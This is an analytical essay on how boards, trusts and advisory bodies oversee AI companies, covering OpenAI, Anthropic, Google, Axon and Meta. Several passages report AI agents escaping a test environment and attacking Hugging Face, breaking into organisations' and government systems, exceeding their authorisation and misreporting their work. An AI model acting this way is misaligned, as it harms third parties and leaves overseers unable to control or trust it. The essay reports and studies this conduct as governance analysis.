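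After a 90-day review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. The journalist Jay Peters quoted OpenAI as saying that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

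Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so a board can do it more easily. Few engineers would resign because a launch slipped by a month. The committee also has more relevant expertise than most bank risk committees, although its four members have other work and oversee a company that employs thousands.

OpenAI's management makes the first decision about safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. The committee "provides oversight of these decisions", so management can release a model unless the committee or the board steps in.

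### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the new company but no longer controlled it. The plan needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, who protect charitable assets in their states. In May 2025, after discussions with both, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control.

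OpenAI's management had announced a restructuring plan, and investors had offered billions of dollars on more favourable terms if it went ahead, but the plan changed after the attorneys general raised concerns. This is better evidence of influence than anything the board did in 2023. OpenAI also faced open letters from former employees and a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit. Moving to Microsoft would have let people escape the directors' authority, but not that of the attorneys general.

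The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, and the foundation about 26 percent. The main conditions the attorneys general obtained were:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
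- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release that would otherwise be allowed.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though the chair may observe company board meetings.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release became part of a commitment to state officials, which is harder for management to withdraw than a promise in a blog post. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency drawing on an Associated Press interview with Kolter, reports that the committee can halt the release of any model it judges unsafe. The foundation can also veto major transactions.

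Two features weaken the foundation's independence. It has appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, according to EIN Presswire's summary, so the two boards have nearly the same members. OpenAI did agree that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, would not be on the company's board. The foundation's wealth also depends on the company. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) put the foundation's stake at $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a 10 percent fall in the company's value would have cost it $13 billion. A director who believes this money could do a great deal of good might hesitate to delay a profitable model.

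The new structure also does little about the threat that defeated the old board, because staff can still resign and investors can still decline to fund the next model. OpenAI may depend on investors even more than before, since SmartAsset cites projections that from 2026 to 2030 it will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in. According to the academic paper on OpenAI's structure, self-appointed guardians could therefore cause another crisis like that of 2023.

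### Musk's lawsuit and the plan to sell shares

Musk sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. He asked the court to remove them, reverse the restructuring and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland decided after about 90 minutes that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

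The ruling left the 2025 structure in place without finding it lawful, because the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, and SFist reports that an antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft remained open.

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted draft documents for a stock market listing but had not decided on a date (Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman has suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027. Nothing announced so far removes the foundation's powers. But after a listing, anyone could see within minutes how far the shares fell when the committee delayed a model. A listing might also help the committee, because securities law would require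 OpenAI to tell shareholders about important risks that it can now keep private.

The board has lost its power to decide when OpenAI has reached AGI. Under the original arrangements, that decision would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft scrapped the terms that depended on AGI, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

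### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses in training

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

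A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the agents did the damage during testing. The committee can also require safeguards inside the company, but it could have done so here only if it had known about a weakness that management had missed or ignored. The Preparedness Framework had a similar gap, because it required safeguards during development only for models that reached its highest risk level, Critical. For less dangerous models, it concentrated on deployment.

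OpenAI took a series of steps over the next ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who explained it in public |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for tasks that could run code or reach the internet | The company |
| 7 August | Paused work on a new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security requirements | The company |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with the largest planned run still on hold | Altman |
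| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards | Brockman |
| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models | The company |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned | The head of safety systems |

The 7 August decision followed tests that could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's rules therefore gave it a reason to tighten security before release. The August pause applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. Altman said capabilities had accelerated and that OpenAI had committed to intervene if they began to outpace its safety work (EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*).

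The stricter security standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff had to pause suspicious activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI could have chosen less demanding measures if it had only wanted to look careful.

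But the pauses came after a public disaster, and management announced and explained them. They show that OpenAI would accept delay in those circumstances, but not whether its board would have imposed one when management wanted to continue.

### Who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, is the closest thing it has to a test of its committee. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. It was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, but Jain said there was a trade-off between that persistence and staying within scope.

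Neither CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* nor NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) mentions the Safety and Security Committee. CBS attributes the decision to delay the model to the company, and NPR adds that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns. On 18 November, OpenAI described its procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. It wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the board committee. This general description does not establish how OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

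The public record therefore does not show whether the committee made the decision, reviewed it or only heard about it. Most likely, staff raised the problem, management decided and the committee was at most briefed. Under the Preparedness Framework, company leaders decide first and are supposed to brief the committee on major releases. If they dropped the model early enough, the committee may have had nothing to review. An executive spoke to the press, but this is weak evidence either way, because executives usually make company announcements even when a board has made the decision.

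The committee could also have had an effect without acting, if managers dropped the model because they expected the committee to reject it. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality makes candid discussion easier, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the committee is active or passive.

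### Other reasons to hold it back

OpenAI would have had good reasons to withhold the model even without a board. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives its user a poor account of what it did is a bad product, and a business customer could lose data or money by using it. On this explanation, withholding the model was ordinary quality control by a company that sells to large firms.

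OpenAI also had fairly little to lose commercially by withholding the update. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had added two more models to the range the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company had moved faster with GPT-6 Astra itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave that model a Critical rating for cyber capabilities on 1 September, and the company began releasing it two days later, after strengthening its protections against misuse (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). The two decisions may be consistent, because a company can make a capable model refuse dangerous requests, whereas a model that ignores the limits on its authority may also get around the safeguards. But OpenAI was also under much more commercial pressure to release GPT-6 Astra than its update.

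Legal liability is another plausible reason. If a similar incident had followed a release, plaintiffs could have used the Hugging Face breach as proof that OpenAI knew the danger. Later lawsuits show that the risk was real. In October eight states sued over harm to ChatGPT users, and on 16 November California sued over the breach itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These suits came after the GPT-6.1 decision, but OpenAI's lawyers could have expected similar ones since July.

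Reputation and politics may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI had disclosed the previous week that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and Altman had recently joined calls for the industry to slow down. OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before AI executives met President Trump and the day before its own developer conference. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story and OpenAI may not have chosen the date. State officials, legislators and nervous customers are a more plausible audience than Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax" and was unlikely to welcome restraint.

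These explanations could all be true at once, and none requires the committee to have acted. The quality and liability explanations are the easiest to support because they fit both the defect Jain described and the company's position after July. They are also less reassuring about a future case in which a dangerous model works well for customers and carries little legal risk, since only people with no stake in the sale would then have much reason to stop it.

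In response to the California suit, OpenAI said that every major AI developer faces the same problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The same week, it named four outside groups to examine its models and controls, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Bonta accuses OpenAI in the suit of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The suit also names the foundation as a defendant, so if the case goes ahead, his lawyers can ask the court for the committee's records.

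## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's foundation has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a similar role to people who own no shares in it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who choose most of the company's directors. The trustees can only elect and remove directors. They cannot manage the company, approve its models or dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, though the directors could.

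### How the trust gained its majority

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) quotes its stated mission, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". This form of company lets directors consider the public but gives them little reason to, since stockholders normally elect them. Anthropic writes that it designed the trust to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit and mission at key junctures. The company created a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds and which entitled the trustees to elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

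On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, to the board. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The majority lasted only until May, when one of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust still had not replaced him by 7 October. The trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but its directors held three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

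Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. CIOL adds that they do so in consultation with Anthropic, which gives the company some say over who oversees it. Turnover has been high. In January 2026 two founding trustees left and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined, but he was no longer a trustee in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees that month:

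- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

The trustees are experienced people whose reputations don't depend on Anthropic. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the trust is supposed to have expertise in that field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bank risk committees had a similar problem when few of their members understood risk. The trustees can ask for expert advice, but they will have trouble recognising a weak safety argument if most of what they hear comes from the company.

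### The founders' share

Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. It had not yet listed as of mid-November. The prospectus sets out five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
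| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes directors for a majority of seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. With seven founders, four people can therefore control a majority of the votes, and if only three were left,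 two could do so. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

Because the founders hold most of the votes, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic expects to use the exemption for its nominating and governance committee, which will include directors who are not independent. Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors. The exemption matters less at Anthropic than at most companies, because the trust fills a majority of the board seats whatever the nominating committee recommends. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had no board committee designated for risk, so the full board had to oversee it.

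The founders' control has advantages for safety. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases could not take over the company by buying its shares. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so they personally gain less from a higher share price. In the filing, Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

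But ordinary shareholders sometimes want more caution than founders do. The Straits Times notes that Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through a special class of shares, for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. Founders' votes can protect a company from short-sighted investors, but they can also let founders resist investors who have noticed a danger.

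### Who can remove the trust

When Anthropic first planned its listing, a supermajority of outside investors could apparently terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, Fortune (2026) reported in June.

The writer known as loops read the charter as amended in September and found nothing that let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's stock to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. The power to terminate the trust was therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict how the trust chose directors. Outsiders therefore could not check what might undo the trust's publicly stated power to elect a majority of the board.

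The new share classes change who can overrule the trust. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can do so together. The employees would vote through Class E stock, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The size of the majority required is less clear.

Outside investors, at any rate, are now unlikely to remove the trust without the founders. A second Financial Express article puts each founder's personal holding after the listing at 1.6 percent of the total vote. If all seven founders vote together, they will have

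50.1 + (7 × 1.6) = 61.3 percent

of the ordinary votes. Suppose, for illustration, that removing the trust took two-thirds of those votes. The founders would need only another 5.4 points. All other stockholders together would have 38.7 percent, far too little to succeed alone. Amazon and Google, which might have led a revolt by investors, will hold stock with no general voting rights.

This makes the trust safer from investors but not from management. All seven founders work at Anthropic, most of them in senior jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, and others run computing, science and research on how the models work. If the trust and management disagreed over a model, the managers could overrule the trust with the support of their staff, which is a serious weakness in a body meant to check them.

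The weakness may fade with time. The trust's stock has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses if enough of them leave. The employees' stock would lapse with it, leaving the trust much stronger. If the trust's stock lapsed first, the founders would presumably elect the whole board, since their 50.1 percent applies to every seat the trust does not fill.

### What it would take to stop a release

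If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model next month and the trustees believed it was too dangerous, the trustees would have to take several steps to try to stop the release.

1. **Learn about the danger.** Under the September charter, Anthropic must notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary product launch may not be among them. The trust also advises leadership on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA, but managers could describe a launch to it as routine.
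2. **Fill any empty seat.** If three directors voted to stop the release and three to allow it, the chief executive could break the tie in favour of releasing the model. The trust would need a fourth director. It left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months, though it could presumably act faster in an emergency.
3. **Win over its own directors.** The trustees elect these directors but do not cast their votes for them. If one of the four disagreed, the trustees could remove that director and elect another.
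4. **Get the board to act.** Four votes out of seven could order management to hold the model back. If the chief executive refused, the same majority could normally dismiss him.

If the board were full and four directors agreed with the trustees, the last step might take only a day. Replacing directors would take longer, and anyone who joined the board to stop a particular model would need time to understand the evidence.

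The order would last until the trust lost its majority or someone overruled the trust. The founders and employees could try to overrule it immediately. Management could also wait, since every trustee's term ends within a year, and staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A determined trust could therefore probably delay a release for some weeks, which may be enough to repair a fault or warn the public. It probably could not keep a model off the market for years if the founders and most employees wanted to sell it.

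### The rewritten safety policy

The most important decision for testing the trust came before it had a majority, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities as its models improve. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 omitted it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

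This condition rests on the argument that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. If its rivals continue, dangerous models will arrive at about the same time, and the developer that stopped will have less influence over how companies build them. The argument is reasonable, particularly for a company that is behind. But every developer without a clear lead can use it, and in a close race no developer has one, so the condition excuses all of them from pausing when a pause would matter most.

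Anthropic's commercial interests also favour the change. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI. The safety argument may still be right, but this gives people outside management good reason to examine it.

Anthropic's board approves the policy, so the directors could have kept the pledge. The trustees themselves had no vote, and the directors they appointed did not become a majority until seven weeks after the rewrite. The rewrite is therefore poor evidence of what a trust-controlled board would do. It is somewhat better evidence about the full board, which did not stop management from weakening a rule meant to restrain it.

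The trust's directors held a majority from mid-April until Kreps left in May, and the trustees could have restored it at any time by filling his seat. In October Anthropic still said it would not slow down alone, although it was willing to accept outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for its rivals. The trustees may have found management's argument convincing, or they may have advised against the change without success. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without minutes or a public statement from the trustees.

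The FDA kept its two-month vaccine standard in 2020 partly because dropping it would have meant a public retreat. Anthropic had also made its pledge public, but it retreated anyway. Unlike the FDA's leaders, who wanted to keep their rule, the people at Anthropic who had made the pledge wanted to be released from it.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic did stop some work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it wrote that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and had paused, for several weeks, the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and error.

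These measures slowed the company down, and they show that it could still pause in a particular case after dropping its general pledge. They are much weaker evidence of the trust's influence, because Anthropic had already suffered an embarrassing failure and management had strong reasons of its own to prevent another. The trust's directors also lacked the votes to impose a pause on an unwilling chief executive, since Kreps's seat was empty all summer and Amodei could have broken a tie. The trustees may have pressed for the measures in private, but Anthropic, like OpenAI that year, announced its pauses itself and gave outsiders no sign that its board had forced them.

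### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

The academic paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which EIN Presswire summarises, questions giving such power to "self-appointed mission guardians" who do not answer to investors. It accepts the usual complaint that they will do too little, since they gain nothing personally by defending the mission, while founders, investors and staff with shares all press them to give way. But it argues that they may also do too much, harming investors and damaging the mission too, because nobody can hold them to account for a costly mistake.

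Its main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream company. When Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the brand's "social mission". The directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever on matters concerning the mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled disputes in private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered sales in Israel inconsistent with the mission.

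Boycotts of the company followed, several US states sold their investments in Unilever, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee everything it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, so by their own standard the directors had made things worse. Unilever's chief executive resigned, the group lost billions of dollars in market value, and in 2025 it separated its ice-cream businesses from the rest.

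The paper counts OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman as a second case in which guardians hurt both investors and their own cause. It predicts that Anthropic will avoid a third because a supermajority of stockholders can terminate the trust, a power the paper calls a "kill switch". Trustees who know that investors can remove them should be less inclined to act rashly.

Two failures among three companies are too few to show how often guardians go wrong. Unilever is also so large that its share price and its chief executive's position depend on much besides a dispute over ice cream. The two decades of private settlements may include cases in which the directors quietly protected the mission. The outcome in Israel also does not fit well with the charge that guardians have too much power, because the directors were able to start an expensive fight but Unilever got its way.

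A kill switch also discourages good decisions along with bad ones. Suppose that stopping a model prevents expected harm of *H* to the world and costs investors *X* in lost profit. Stopping it is worthwhile for everyone together if *H* > *X*. But if investors would bear only a share *s* of the harm, they gain from stopping the model only if

*s* × *H* > *X*

If a model would cause harm of 100, of which investors would bear one-tenth, and stopping it would cost them 20, then stopping it leaves the world 80 better off overall and investors 10 worse off. Investors who cared only about their own returns would want to remove trustees who had made the right decision. They would also want to remove trustees who had stopped a harmless model, and the switch works the same way in both cases.

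The new share classes also weaken the paper's reassurance to investors, who can probably no longer use the switch without the founders. The founders may judge a model's dangers better than a pension fund would, but they are also the people most likely to have wanted the model released.

Boards that answer to investors have also failed, though the paper's argument favours them by comparison. Stockholders could vote out the directors of Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo, yet both boards did too little, at great cost to investors and the public. Accountability to investors protects a company from directors who sacrifice profit for a mistaken cause, but it does little to prevent mistakes that are profitable for the first few years.

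## Company-funded advisory boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Anthropic's trustees can at least elect directors, which the outside boards at Google, Axon and Meta could never do. Google's council and Axon's ethics board could only give advice. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it can only advise on general policy.

### Google's council of 2019

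On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. They included a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former deputy secretary of state. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote for Google that the council would meet four times that year, starting in April, and that the company planned to publish a report on its discussions. He gave the council no power over products and did not promise that Google would respond to its advice.

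Time reported that within a week one member had withdrawn and Google staff were petitioning against another. According to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019), the staff objected to the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The choice of a drone company executive had also revived worries about military uses of AI. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

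The council probably never met, so nobody knows whether Google would have listened to it. Google picked the members itself and could abolish the council by adding a note to its original announcement. Open nominations might have brought out the objections earlier. But a council acceptable to every employee might have been less useful, since Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

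Axon, the company that makes the Taser stun gun, had an ethics board of experts in technology, policing and privacy. In spring 2022 the members voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew that Axon could ignore the vote, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need, and they began writing a public report.

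On 2 June, shortly after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live video and AI helping to decide when to activate them. The ethics board had warned Axon for years against such constant surveillance and had pleaded with it to hold back the announcement. Axon had promised to consult the members. The chief executive, Rick Smith, said in an interview that he was pressing ahead because the drone could save lives, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

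Nine members resigned on 6 June. The same day, Axon said it was "pausing work on this project" to consult further, as Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not. That person may have objected more to the scale of the new plan and the broken promise to consult than to the idea of an armed drone.

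The members had tried a vote and private pleading, but Axon changed course only after they resigned. Smith credited the wider public discussion, so other critics may also have influenced the decision. Still, the resignations were a strong sanction, because respected experts on the ethics board gave Axon credibility and could withdraw it without anyone's permission.

Resignation has limits as a sanction. Members can use it only once, and by leaving they lose access to the company's plans. Its effect also depends on the company caring about its reputation. Three FDA advisers resigned over aducanumab, but the agency did not withdraw its approval. Axon paused its plan but did not cancel it, and the members who had left could not prevent the company from returning to the idea.

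The ethics board had been more effective before 2022, according to the members who resigned. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits it with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and to get a tool for collecting social media data withdrawn. This is fairly credible, because people leaving in protest had little reason to flatter the company. Advice apparently worked while Axon's management was open to persuasion, but once Smith had committed himself publicly, the members' only strong option was to resign.

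### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created the Oversight Board because, he said, the company should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety alone. The board began work in 2020 and had 20 members in July 2026. Members review Meta's decisions to remove a post or leave it up, and test each one against Meta's policies and its human rights commitments. The board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* states that Meta must carry out the rulings. In a September 2026 case, the members ordered Meta to remove a fake video of a British politician that contained hate speech against refugees.

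Some rulings on a single user have had large political consequences. In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to restrict Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but it ruled that an indefinite suspension broke the company's rules and required Meta to reconsider how long the suspension should last.

Meta gave the Oversight Board more independence than Google or Axon gave theirs. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already paid. According to Meta, the company cannot dismiss members, and its employees and their spouses cannot join. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own, as one of its founding members wrote in Just Security.

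No law requires Meta to obey the rulings, however. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the rulings "technically bind no one" and that the Oversight Board exists "at the whim of its creator". Meta is bound only by its own promise to obey them. Breaking that promise would be embarrassing, and obeying a ruling on one post usually requires little of the company.

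### How often Meta follows the advice

The Oversight Board also recommends changes to Meta's general rules and how it enforces them. Meta promises to respond publicly within 60 days but does not have to agree. Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. This figure includes proposals Meta is only considering, so the share it has carried out must be lower.

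The Oversight Board's own figure, in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), is 74 percent of 317 recommendations. This includes work in progress and work that Meta says it was already doing. The recommendations did not cause any work that Meta was already doing.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* uses the label "complete" for partial as well as full implementation. In one recommendation, the Oversight Board wanted former users of CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used to study posts on Meta's platforms, to get access to a replacement within three weeks of applying. To check this, it asked for a full list of those users and proof that at least 75 percent had got access in time. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy. It described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation complete.

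A percentage also treats every recommendation as equally important. A better measure would be

(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

where each *w* is the importance of a recommendation and each *a* is the share of it that the company has carried out. Suppose that a board makes eight minor recommendations with a weight of 1 and two major ones with a weight of 10. A company that adopts only the minor ones has followed 80 percent of the advice by number, but 8 ÷ 28, or about 29 percent, by importance. People would disagree about the weights, but the ordinary percentage already assumes that they are all equal.

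The Oversight Board publishes more detailed assessments. Its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* lists seven categories, which separate changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from those it only reports.

Some of the advice has had practical effects. Meta began labelling content created or altered with AI, and gave users more specific notices when it removed posts after formal government reports. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the rate of such notices rose over one year by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. These changes help users but did not require Meta to give up a policy its leaders cared about.

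### The January 2025 policy change

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced a change that management plainly cared about and that affected how Meta ran its whole business. It came two weeks before Trump, whom the company had once suspended, returned to the presidency. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and removed hate-speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. It would now act on many kinds of rule-breaking post only if a user complained.

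In April the Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the change "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing about any earlier study of its effects on human rights, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. The complaint strongly suggests that Meta had not consulted the board, though it does not rule out a private warning.

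Meta could have asked for an advisory opinion first. It asked for one later that year, when it wanted to extend Community Notes, the system of user comments that replaced fact-checking, to other countries. By then Meta had already chosen the system, so the members could advise only on where and how to expand it.

The Oversight Board also asked Meta to delete the word "transgenderism" from its new hate-speech rules and to study how the rules affected vulnerable groups. In June 2025 Meta replied that it was assessing the feasibility of both, and its public list still gave that status on 5 June 2026. It seems unlikely that Meta needed a year to assess whether it could delete a word. Both recommendations nevertheless fit Meta's description of the 80 percent.

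The Oversight Board apparently had no say beforehand in Meta's most important policy decision since the board was created and, on the points above, had little effect afterwards. Meta was entitled to change its rules, and there was a case for removing fewer posts. The board itself has often criticised the company for deleting legitimate political speech.

### Money and standing in 2026

The trust protects money that Meta has already paid but cannot make the company pay more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (April 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Meta might stop funding the board after 2028. They said Meta had cut funding significantly in 2026, had signalled further cuts, and was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

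In late May Meta committed another $13 million (heise online, *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*), enough to keep the Oversight Board running through 2028. In 2024 it had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The new money adds to what the trust already holds, so we can't work out the size of the cuts from these two figures.

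The board's members have continued to criticise Meta, although the hope of another payment gives them a reason to be polite. On 20 October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) listed recent failures before elections, including the removal of an Instagram account belonging to the "No Kings" protesters in the United States and restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked, and it was still asking in 2026.

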